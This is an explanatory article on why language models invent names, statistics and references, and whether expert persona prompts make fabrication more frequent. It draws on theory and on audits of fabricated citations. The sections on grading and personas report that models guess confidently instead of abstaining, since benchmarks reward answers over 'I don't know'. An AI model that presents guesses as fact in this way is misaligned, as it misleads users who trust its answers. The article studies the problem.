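# Confident expert personas and invented details in language model output

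## Characters, encoded knowledge and invented details

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain made-up names, dates, statistics and references. Users and developers often tell a model to answer as an expert ("You are a world-class physicist"), hoping for a better answer. That instruction might make invented details more frequent, or it might only make them more convincing. Telling these possibilities apart requires distinctions that people often blur when they talk about what a chatbot "knows".

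### How a model writes

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this loop. No step in this loop compares a sentence with a source unless a developer connects the model to a search engine or a database.

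The picking step is called sampling. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws a token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at T = 1 and become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. A number called the random seed fixes the draws, so the same question can get a different answer under a new seed.

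A chat assistant also writes in the voice of a particular speaker, called its *persona* or character. Developers usually place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, where the user does not see them. If those instructions describe a patient tutor, the most likely continuation is text that a patient tutor would write. An *expert persona* is one that the prompt describes as an authority. Developers also shape a default character through post-training, a later phase in which they adjust the network to favour answers they rate highly.

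Persona prompts change the text that models write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers collected 145,090 posts and comments that models had written under assigned personas, and trained a simple classifier on word and letter patterns to identify which of 43 personas had been used for each text. On the output of one model, Gemma, the classifier was right 50.8% of the time, 22 times the rate of chance. The test measures how recognisable each persona's writing is and does not check whether its facts are right.

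In a made-up example, a chatbot's system prompt begins "You are a professor of cardiology". A user asks for a study supporting the claim that a daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure in people over seventy. The professor replies that Harlan and Voss, writing in *Annals of Ambulatory Cardiology* in 2014, found a fall of 11%. The authors, journal and percentage are also fictitious.

### The network and the character

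The network computed the probabilities behind that reply, and the professor is a character in the resulting text. Shanahan and colleagues call the network a simulator and the character a simulacrum, and insist that what is true of one need not be true of the other. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same distinction by comparing the network to an author and its characters to the people in the author's stories. They consider the assistant that users talk to one of these characters, "a very different type of entity" from the network.

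The professor's confident citation is weak evidence that the network has any such study stored. Professors in books, lectures and interviews cite studies without much hesitation, so the role calls for a confident citation either way. Marks and colleagues report a clear case of invention, in which a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. The detail suits a human shopkeeper, and Marks and colleagues think such details appear because the network draws on the many human speakers in its training text.

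A character's denial of knowledge is also poor evidence that the model lacks it. A prompt that asks for a physician from the year 1600 may well produce a character who has never heard that blood circulates, but the same model will explain circulation when asked directly.

Shanahan and colleagues make a related point with the game of twenty questions. A model agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions, and at the end reveals an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes reveal a different object that fits just as well. The model had not chosen an object at the start, unless it had written one down in hidden notes. Similarly, when the professor mentions "a study", the phrase need not refer to any particular study.

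It is unclear how far this picture holds for commercial assistants. Shanahan and colleagues argued it for base models, networks before any post-training, and warned that the line between simulator and simulacrum may start to break down after post-training. Marks and colleagues extend it to post-trained assistants but are unsure how complete an account it gives. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats the idea that networks learn to simulate speakers as a hypothesis and says the word "persona" remains vague. The argument about evidence needs only the observation that one network gives different answers to the same question under different prompts, so an answer under one prompt is a poor guide to what the network can produce under another.

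### Hallucination and confabulation

People commonly use the word *hallucination* for any false statement that a language model presents as fact, whatever the cause. Researchers have often defined it more narrowly, as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the word has come to cover a wide range of factual failures.

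Farquhar and colleagues think it is unhelpful to group together hallucinations with different causes, and they single out one kind, which they call *confabulation*. A confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The term excludes misconceptions that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

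Asking again is therefore the natural test, and Shanahan and colleagues had proposed it the year before. A model that is making things up should give answers that scatter in meaning when a user regenerates them. A model with a false or outdated fact in its weights should repeat itself. Their example is a network whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which goes on naming France as champion. (Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, turns the scatter into a number.)

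Other authors use "confabulation" differently. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, apply it to hallucinations in general, which they interpret as a sign of a storytelling impulse. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* keeps arbitrariness in the definition but adds that the model must lack the knowledge to support an answer. The Sotorasib example may not meet that condition, because the right answer turns up in some of the samples, which suggests that the network has stored something relevant and retrieves it unreliably.

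An *invented detail* is a specific name, number, date, quotation or reference that corresponds to nothing real. The wrong answer about Sotorasib is a confabulation without an invented detail, because KRAS G12D is a real mutation. If the professor cites Harlan and Voss in all ten samples, the reference is still invented, but it is no longer a confabulation, and asking again will not expose it.

### What a network encodes

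We need a way to test what the network has stored before we can say that the professor invented a study because the network contained no real one, and there is no agreed test. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares standard philosophical definitions of knowledge with the way language model researchers use the word, and finds inconsistencies and gaps. It also surveys 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they prefer. As a working definition, a network has *encoded knowledge* of a fact if it reproduces the fact reliably under some neutral way of asking, or if researchers can read the fact from its internal state.

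The first half of that definition is easy to apply to short questions. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked a network each quiz question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, after showing it three worked examples. They counted six exact matches with the reference answer as knowledge and zero matches as a lack of it. On the quiz set TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B got all six answers right for 66.0% of questions, none right for 30.6%, and some right for the remaining 3.4%. The split looks clean, though the low temperature must account for some of that, since it makes the network more likely to repeat the same answer.

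A model that passes the test can still answer wrongly elsewhere. Llama correctly answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

Failing the test is less conclusive still. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. For a question q, pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer ã, score each answer with some function S, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

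K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) ÷ (number of all pairs)

If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the correct answer outscores three of them, K is 0.75. By design, K depends on the choice of S. An "external" S uses only the probabilities that the network assigns to tokens. An "internal" S is a small classifier that takes the network's hidden activations as input and is trained on separate questions. Gekhman and colleagues compared the two on about 1,700 questions and three networks, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The internal score showed more knowledge in all three networks, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the network never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

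A test of the HACK type would record those questions as gaps in knowledge. Whether that is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the candidates by hand wherever sampling had missed it, so their measure gives credit for recognizing an answer, much as a multiple-choice exam does. A network might rank a real cardiology study first among ten candidates and still never name it when the professor is asked for one. That kind of knowledge doesn't help a user who wants a reference. Any claim that a network lacks a fact is therefore relative to the test used.

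### Four cases

With a test in hand, the professor's possible replies fall into four cases.

| Case | Network | Character | In the cardiology example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | encodes the fact | states it | The professor cites a real study with its real result |
| Misstatement | encodes the fact | says something false | The professor gives the wrong result for a study that the network reports correctly under a plain prompt |
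| Invention | lacks the fact | supplies one | The professor cites Harlan and Voss |
| Abstention | lacks the fact | declines | The professor says that no such study comes to mind |

The grid is a simplification, because a network can guess a fact it lacks or decline to state one it encodes. Misstatements can also have different causes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu tested questions about easily confused scientists, among other tasks, and concluded that some hallucinations come from biased inference rather than from missing knowledge alone.

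Misstatement and invention still need different remedies. Better prompting might recover a fact that the network encodes, but no prompt can recover a study that it never stored. In that case, the only good outcomes are that the model abstains or checks an outside source.

The cases also show two ways an expert persona could do harm. It could turn accurate reports into misstatements by pulling the network away from the answer it would give to a plain question. It could also turn abstentions into inventions, because a professor with no study to cite is out of character. An experiment that compares the persona with a neutral prompt can detect either effect if it counts abstentions separately. The persona might instead only express the same errors in better prose, which would leave the counts unchanged.

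The effect of a persona on the fabrication rate can depend on whether the rate is measured against references given or questions asked. Suppose, hypothetically, that a neutral prompt gets 40 references and 60 refusals from 100 questions, and that 10 of the references are fabricated. The professor persona gives a reference for all 100 questions, and 25 are fabricated. The fabrication rate is 25% of references given in both cases, but it rises from 10% to 25% of questions asked. Both measures are legitimate, but a study that doesn't specify which one it uses can support either the conclusion that the persona increases fabrication or the conclusion that it has no effect. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which reviews the research on false references, found published rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and the way of asking. It attributes the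 difficulty of comparing these rates to differences in prompting, in the fields checked and in the definition of a hallucination.

### Format and content

A reader who sees only the professor's reply cannot tell which case it belongs to, and the reason lies in how networks learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* contrasts spelling and matching parentheses, which follow consistent patterns, with arbitrary facts such as a pet's birthday, which follow none. More training removes errors of the first sort. It cannot teach a network to predict a birthday from patterns. (The formal argument belongs to the theories of why models invent.)

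Every reference list in the training text shows the network the format of a reference, with surnames, initials, year, title, journal, volume and pages. But any one reference may appear in only a handful of documents. The network can therefore learn the format of a cardiology citation while storing very few actual citations.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no access to search in the study. When asked for papers on a method of customer analysis, the model produced a reference with four authors, a title, a journal, a volume, an issue number and a page range, all in the proper order. The paper does not exist, but some of the author names, the opening of the title and the journal appear to come from different real publications.

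Niimi then had the model list five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct and 17 matched no known paper. The other 68 referred to a real paper but got some of its details wrong. So the four cases apply separately to each detail of a reference, since the network can encode a paper's title but not its page numbers.

Accuracy rose with the number of times other works had cited a paper, which Niimi uses as a stand-in for how often the record occurs in the training text. The rise was steepest at around 90 citations, and records became nearly perfect at around 1,250. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts, while co-authors and journal names needed roughly 1,000 citations. The publication year showed no relation to citation count (a correlation of 0.04), and Niimi suspects that the model picks a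 year when the topic was busy. If so, the professor's "2014" would look plausible because it is a guess at what is typical. The thresholds rest on 100 records from one model in one discipline, so I would not apply the exact numbers to cardiology. The order in which details fail is more likely to hold elsewhere, because the review of false references also reports that titles are the most accurate field and that all models make errors in numerical details.

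Good prose, like good formatting, is not a reliable sign that an answer is true. Sui and colleagues used a classifier trained to detect narratives to score how story-like dialogue responses were in three collections. False responses scored higher than truthful ones in all three, and more story-like responses also tended to be slightly more coherent. However, people wrote much of that text. In the one collection whose false responses all came from ChatGPT, the averages were 0.655 for false responses and 0.638 for true ones, a gap far too small to show whether an individual answer is true.

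## Theories of why models invent details, and what each predicts about expert personas

Networks easily learn the format of a citation, which explains why an invented reference looks right, but not why a network writes one when it could write "I don't know". Researchers have offered four explanations, based on the statistics of the training text, the tests that developers use to compare models, the characters that a network imitates, and the reliability of the writers it learned from. Only the last gives a clear reason to expect more accurate answers from an expert persona.

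### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, concluded that a network would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their conclusion applies to facts that no rule can predict from other facts, such as a woman named Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write such sentences all the time, so a network that predicts text well must give them some probability, but almost any that it makes up will be false.

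Suppose that a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and that 20 million of them are *singletons*, meaning that that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton rate is then 20%. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contained that person's birthday. An estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 uses this rate to predict that about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text did not contain.

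A network that predicts such statements well must therefore make about 20% of its own birthday statements about people whose birthdays were not in its training data. It has no reason to prefer any of the 365 possible dates, so on average it gets 364 in 365 of these statements wrong, and just under 20% of all its birthday statements will be false.

Kalai and Vempala call a network with this property calibrated. They borrow the word from weather forecasting, where rain should fall on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. They use it to describe how well the network's probabilities match real text, not how confident an assistant sounds.

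Their model had no questions in it and no "I don't know". OpenAI's 2025 preprint added both, as does its published successor in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026). For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training statements, and δ is the network's departure from calibration. In the birthday example, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million. A calibrated network (δ = 0) then has an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With only 10,000 statements, the third term is about 0.9, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing about the error rate.

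The floor also disappears if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which the network only learns to predict text. If scaling the probabilities of all its high-probability statements up or down together would improve its predictions, training would already have made that change. Post-training has other goals, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after post-training. The theorem therefore does not imply that a commercial assistant must invent anything. OpenAI gives the example of an imaginary system that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated.

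Kalai and Vempala also assume that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker condition, under which the chance may differ from the average by some fixed factor. It also notes that, without a further assumption about probabilities, the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. The equal-chances assumption suits statements about lunches better than citations, because a made-up study with real cardiologists and a real journal is more likely to exist than one with random names, and a network can learn such regularities.

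References also fit the theorem badly because most papers should appear many times in the training text, since authors list them on web pages and CVs and several indexes list them again. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a network to invent reference titles, but models still do. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores such facts less reliably than a database filled from the same text. They put letter-counting errors in the same class. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because it processes tokens instead of letters.

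Niimi's audit supports this explanation because GPT-4.1 made errors even about papers with hundreds of citations, which a theory about facts seen only once in training cannot explain.

An expert persona doesn't change the singleton rate, which depends on the training text, but it can change how often the network abstains. In the theorem, each question has its own probability of receiving an answer in the training text instead of "I don't know", and a calibrated network answers with the same probability. If the network is asked 100 questions about birthdays it never saw, and people answer such questions 40% of the time, it will give about 40 wrong dates. If people who speak as experts answer 90% of the time, it will give about 90 with an expert persona. The theory does not supply these percentages, which are needed to predict the effect of the professor persona.

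### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training reduces invention and gives developers a chance to teach a model to abstain. OpenAI argues that the tests developers use to compare models discourage abstaining, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. More generally, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one is above zero, so abstaining never has the highest expected score.

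The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. OpenAI examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit.

These scores can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy.

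The remedy that OpenAI proposes is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Let p be the model's probability of being right, and let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

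For t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain, and at exactly 90% it is 0, the same as for abstaining. The blind birthday guess now loses almost nine points on average. (For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) Setting t to 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

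Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four commercial models, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under the usual scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, although the scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The models also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a model would score by always replying "I don't know".

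The experiment shows which scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under either rule, so the claim that past grading led today's models to guess is still an inference from incentives.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model needs a signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones to abstain on the right questions, and that calibrated confidence may not provide one. If a model is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain.

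The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found published values between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In their simulation, which had an AUROC of 0.71, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. If these figures hold for commercial models, better grading would reduce errors but also lead models to withhold many right answers.

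On the grading account, an expert persona should have little effect. The default assistant already guesses, and its guesses are already confident and specific. OpenAI's example is a model that answers "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. "You are a world-class physicist" also doesn't indicate how serious a mistake would be. A persona that implies high stakes, such as a pharmacist whose error could kill a patient, might make models abstain more often, since the four models did respond to stated penalties.

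### Writing what an expert would write

The view of the network as a simulator of characters puts the professor at the centre of the explanation. Shanahan and colleagues describe the network as holding many possible characters in play at once, with each new line of dialogue ruling some of them out. Marks and colleagues add that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the default assistant. One can write the idea as a weighted average:

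P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(reply | character, prompt)

The sum runs over all the characters that fit the prompt. Suppose there are only two, and the question is one whose answer the network lacks. A careful writer abstains 80% of the time on such questions, and a confident writer 10%. If a neutral prompt gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the network abstains 59% of the time. If the professor prompt shifts the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, abstention falls to 24%. Nothing in this calculation adds a fact to the network. (The numbers are hypothetical, and the formula describes outputs only. Shanahan and colleagues stress that they do not mean that the network explicitly represents the characters.)

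If experts in the training text cite sources and seldom decline a question, an expert persona should make a model attempt more answers and give more detail without adding to its knowledge. The persona can still look like an improvement on an ordinary accuracy test. For example, a neutral prompt might yield 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions on 100 questions. With an expert persona, the model might also attempt the remaining 40 and get 4 right by luck. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 54%, but the share of attempted answers that are right would fall from 83% to 54%. If each right answer earned 1 point and each error lost 9, the total score would drop from −40 to −360.

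The weakest step is the premise that experts in the training text rarely decline to answer. Neither Shanahan and colleagues nor Marks and colleagues count how often they do. Published text probably does favour answers, because people rarely publish on questions they have nothing to say about. But scientific papers also contain a great deal of hedging, and a cardiologist may well decline a question about tax law. An expert persona could make a model more cautious outside the stated field, and the role-play account could also explain that result, because its predictions are only as definite as the description of the character.

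Models also invent details when the prompt includes no expert persona. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for and received three different wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and a stock-exchange fund. The role-play account could reasonably explain this by treating the default assistant as a helpful character that tends to give an answer. But then adding the word "professor" to the prompt may change little, because the default character already behaves like one.

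Some evidence supports the claim that a persona does not change what a model knows. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) found that persona prompts changed what a model asserted but had little effect on its internal representation of truth. If persona prompts instead interfere with recall, as a rival conjecture holds, accuracy should fall even on facts the model encodes.

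An expert persona could also do harm by changing only the tone. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, since an honestly hedged error is "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They want a model's wording to reflect its internal uncertainty, so that "I'm not sure" means it might well answer differently if asked again. A professor persona that drops the hedges removes that information, and by their definition hallucination would increase even if every name and number stayed the same.

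### Learning from reliable authors

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) starts from similar premises but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its "persona hypothesis" is that a network can group the writers in its training text by shared features and use these groups to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers report supporting evidence from language models and a synthetic setup.

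For example, the network's training data includes many people's claims that humans use only 10% of their brains, along with neuroscientists' statements that this is false. If the writers who get this right resemble, in style and vocabulary, the writers who are right about vaccines and the age of the Earth, the network could treat them as one group. It could then continue a text in their style with the kind of claim they make, even on a topic where the training data includes few of them. If the words "You are a neuroscientist" evoke that group, the network becomes more likely to say that the myth is false, and accuracy should rise.

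The mechanism chooses between continuations for which the network already has some basis, so it could correct misstatements but not supply missing knowledge. It might even encourage invention. Scholarly writing in the training text nearly always cites works that exist, and a network that copies the style also produces citations. If it has not stored a suitable paper, the style does not guarantee that the work it cites exists.

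The hypothesis also concerns features that the network infers from a body of text, and a job title in a system prompt is much weaker evidence about a speaker. Reliable physicists seldom call themselves world-class. People who do may be characters in novels or have something to sell, and if the network has learned that pattern, the phrase could evoke unreliable speakers. And if post-training has already moved an assistant's default character toward the reliable writers, an expert persona has little left to add.

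### Where the predictions differ

The theories overlap, and more than one may be right. For example, an expert persona could correct a popular myth and then invent a reference for the correction. If so, an experiment that used only questions with well-known answers would support the truthful-author account, while one that asked for obscure references would support the role-play account.

The table gives the expected effect of replacing a neutral prompt with an expert persona. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer.

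| Account | Accuracy | Abstention | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons | No gain on facts that the network never stored | Changes only if experts in the training text abstain more or less than others | No prediction |
| Grading | No change | Low already; rises if the prompt implies that errors are costly | High already |
| Role-play | Little change, apart from lucky guesses; a smaller share of attempts is right | Falls | Rises |
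| Truthful author | Rises where the network encodes the right answer | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

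## Audits of invented references in real use

References are the easiest invented details to count, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Researchers have counted invented ones in text they asked a model to write and in published papers.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews in April 2023 on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the economic effects of Brexit. Every prompt began "I want you to act as an academic researcher" and asked for at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for all 636 references in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and other databases. If a paper did not turn up, they browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors matched or nearly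 matched an existing work, even if the journal or year was wrong.

By this test, GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 had invented 18% of its 414. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, such as a wrong volume number or date. The average number of invented references per review fell less sharply, from 2.9 with GPT-3.5 to 1.8 with GPT-4, because GPT-4 gave almost twice as many references.

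### Automating the lookup

Hand searches are too slow for large audits. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a program to check 69,557 references from ten commercial models, which covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. For each reference, the program searches three bibliographic indexes (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scores how well the records it finds match:

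score = 100 × (0.6T + 0.2A + 0.2Y)

T is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A measures the overlap in authors' surnames, and Y measures whether the years agree. A score of 80 or more is a confirmed match, and 65 to 79 is a probable one. Naser counts everything below 80 as hallucinated in the headline rates.

If a model cites a real paper with the right authors and year but changes one word of its seven-word title, the two titles share six of their eight distinct words, so T is 0.75 and the score is 85. If the model changes two words, the titles share five of nine and the score falls to 73. A reader would still find the paper easily, but the reference counts as a hallucination in the headline rate. A reference with the exact title and year of a real paper but entirely wrong authors scores 80, which is a confirmed match.

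The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The table gives the share of each model's references that fall below it.

| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
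| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower threshold probably gives the better estimate of how many references were invented. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 of them as real. Most of the supposed hallucinations were in this range. Only 6% scored below 30, the range Naser describes as having no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. Niimi's hand-checked records also contained far more damaged references than entirely invented ones.

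Both columns may still understate how often these models invent references from memory. Some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to choose five, a much easier task. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), where models also chose from supplied papers, no model had more than 1.2% of its citations fall outside the list. Naser's totals seem to include the responses to these easier prompts, because 41.7% of references in the whole collection were hallucinated at the 80-point threshold, which is lower than both the 74.1% for prompts that asked for recent papers and the 55.0% for prompts that asked for foundational ones.

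Naser also looked for ways to detect invented references without a database. One was a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, including the number of authors and the wording of the journal name. Its AUROC was 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models not seen in training. Invented references listed fewer authors than real ones and used "et al." 5% of the time, compared with 22% for real ones.

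Another method was to compare models. Titles given by only one model matched a real record 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by at least three. The second figure may be too high if it includes the prompts that gave every model the same list. The method would also reject real papers that only one model recalled, which are likely to be less famous.

### Which references come out right

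To put a number on the link between citation counts and accuracy, Niimi measured how similar 81 of GPT-4.1's references to existing papers were to the true records, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The best-fitting line was

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(number of citations)

This gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Citation counts explained 56% of the variation. The line does not directly measure how often the model invents a paper, because an invented paper has no true record to compare with.

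Errors also occur in references to very famous papers. GPT-4.1 listed the correct authors for a paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, that had 19,612 citations, but gave its title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The second half of that title is not in the real one. The paper's lead author has two famous papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers have published surveys with similarly worded titles. Niimi suggests that the model merged several of these records.

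In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o to simulate an academic researcher and write reviews of three mental disorders, each with at least 20 citations. They looked up the 176 references by hand. GPT-4o had invented 4 of 68 references (6%) for major depressive disorder, which has a large literature. It had invented 17 of 60 (28%) for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 (29%) for body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied less.

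Linardon and colleagues also compared general reviews with specialised ones on digital treatments. For binge eating disorder, the specialised review had a higher share of invented references than the general one (46% against 17%), but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher share (32% against 24%). Each figure comes from a single review, so one unusual response could account for much of the difference.

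Naser's results fit the same explanation. The rate of hallucinated references at the 80-point threshold was 26.6% in AI, which has a large online literature, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where many papers require a subscription. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent papers, which have had less time to collect citations and may have appeared after the model's training ended. The papers that the models cited correctly had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100.

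An expert persona could seem less reliable just because people ask it harder questions. Someone who sets up a "professor of cardiology" may well want recent, specialised studies, which language models recall worst. A fair test has to ask the model the same questions with and without the persona.

### Newer models, with and without search

Newer models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and 31.8% were correct in every field checked.

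Only two of the 26 models ever declined to give a reference. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lowest fabrication rate across all responses, largely because it answered only about half the time. If that rate was 10.2%, about 20% of the references it gave were invented.

ChatGPT-5 still invented some references when it could search the web, although search should help because a model can then copy a reference from a real page. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested it with 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. Five graders each asked all 70, which produced 2,736 references. By their definition, 7.13% of these were fabrications, but only 49.34% were correct in every detail, and 8% of responses had no reference errors.

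This fabrication rate could be too high, because Bernstein and colleagues counted any study missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research, as fabricated. They also did not record when ChatGPT-5 used its search tool, so their results show what a user of the product might receive but not how much search helped.

### Why a quick glance is not enough

Invented references usually contain real parts. In Walters and Wilder's study, 98% of the articles that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented were attributed to real journals. Models also often use the names of well-known researchers, so *Harlan and Voss* would look more convincing if the names belonged to two well-known cardiologists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but the wrong authors. The listed authors were all prominent scholars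 in the field, so a reader who recognised them might not check further.

An invented reference can have a working link. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a publication, for 33 of its invented references. Of these DOIs, 21 led to real papers on unrelated subjects and 12 did not work.

A proper lookup test asks whether all the details belong to the same work. First, search for the exact title in a bibliographic index. If a record appears, compare its authors, year and journal with those in the reference, and check that the DOI leads to the same paper. If no record appears, look through the journal's own table of contents, because indexes are incomplete. (Asking the model whether its reference is real is a separate test, and an unreliable one.)

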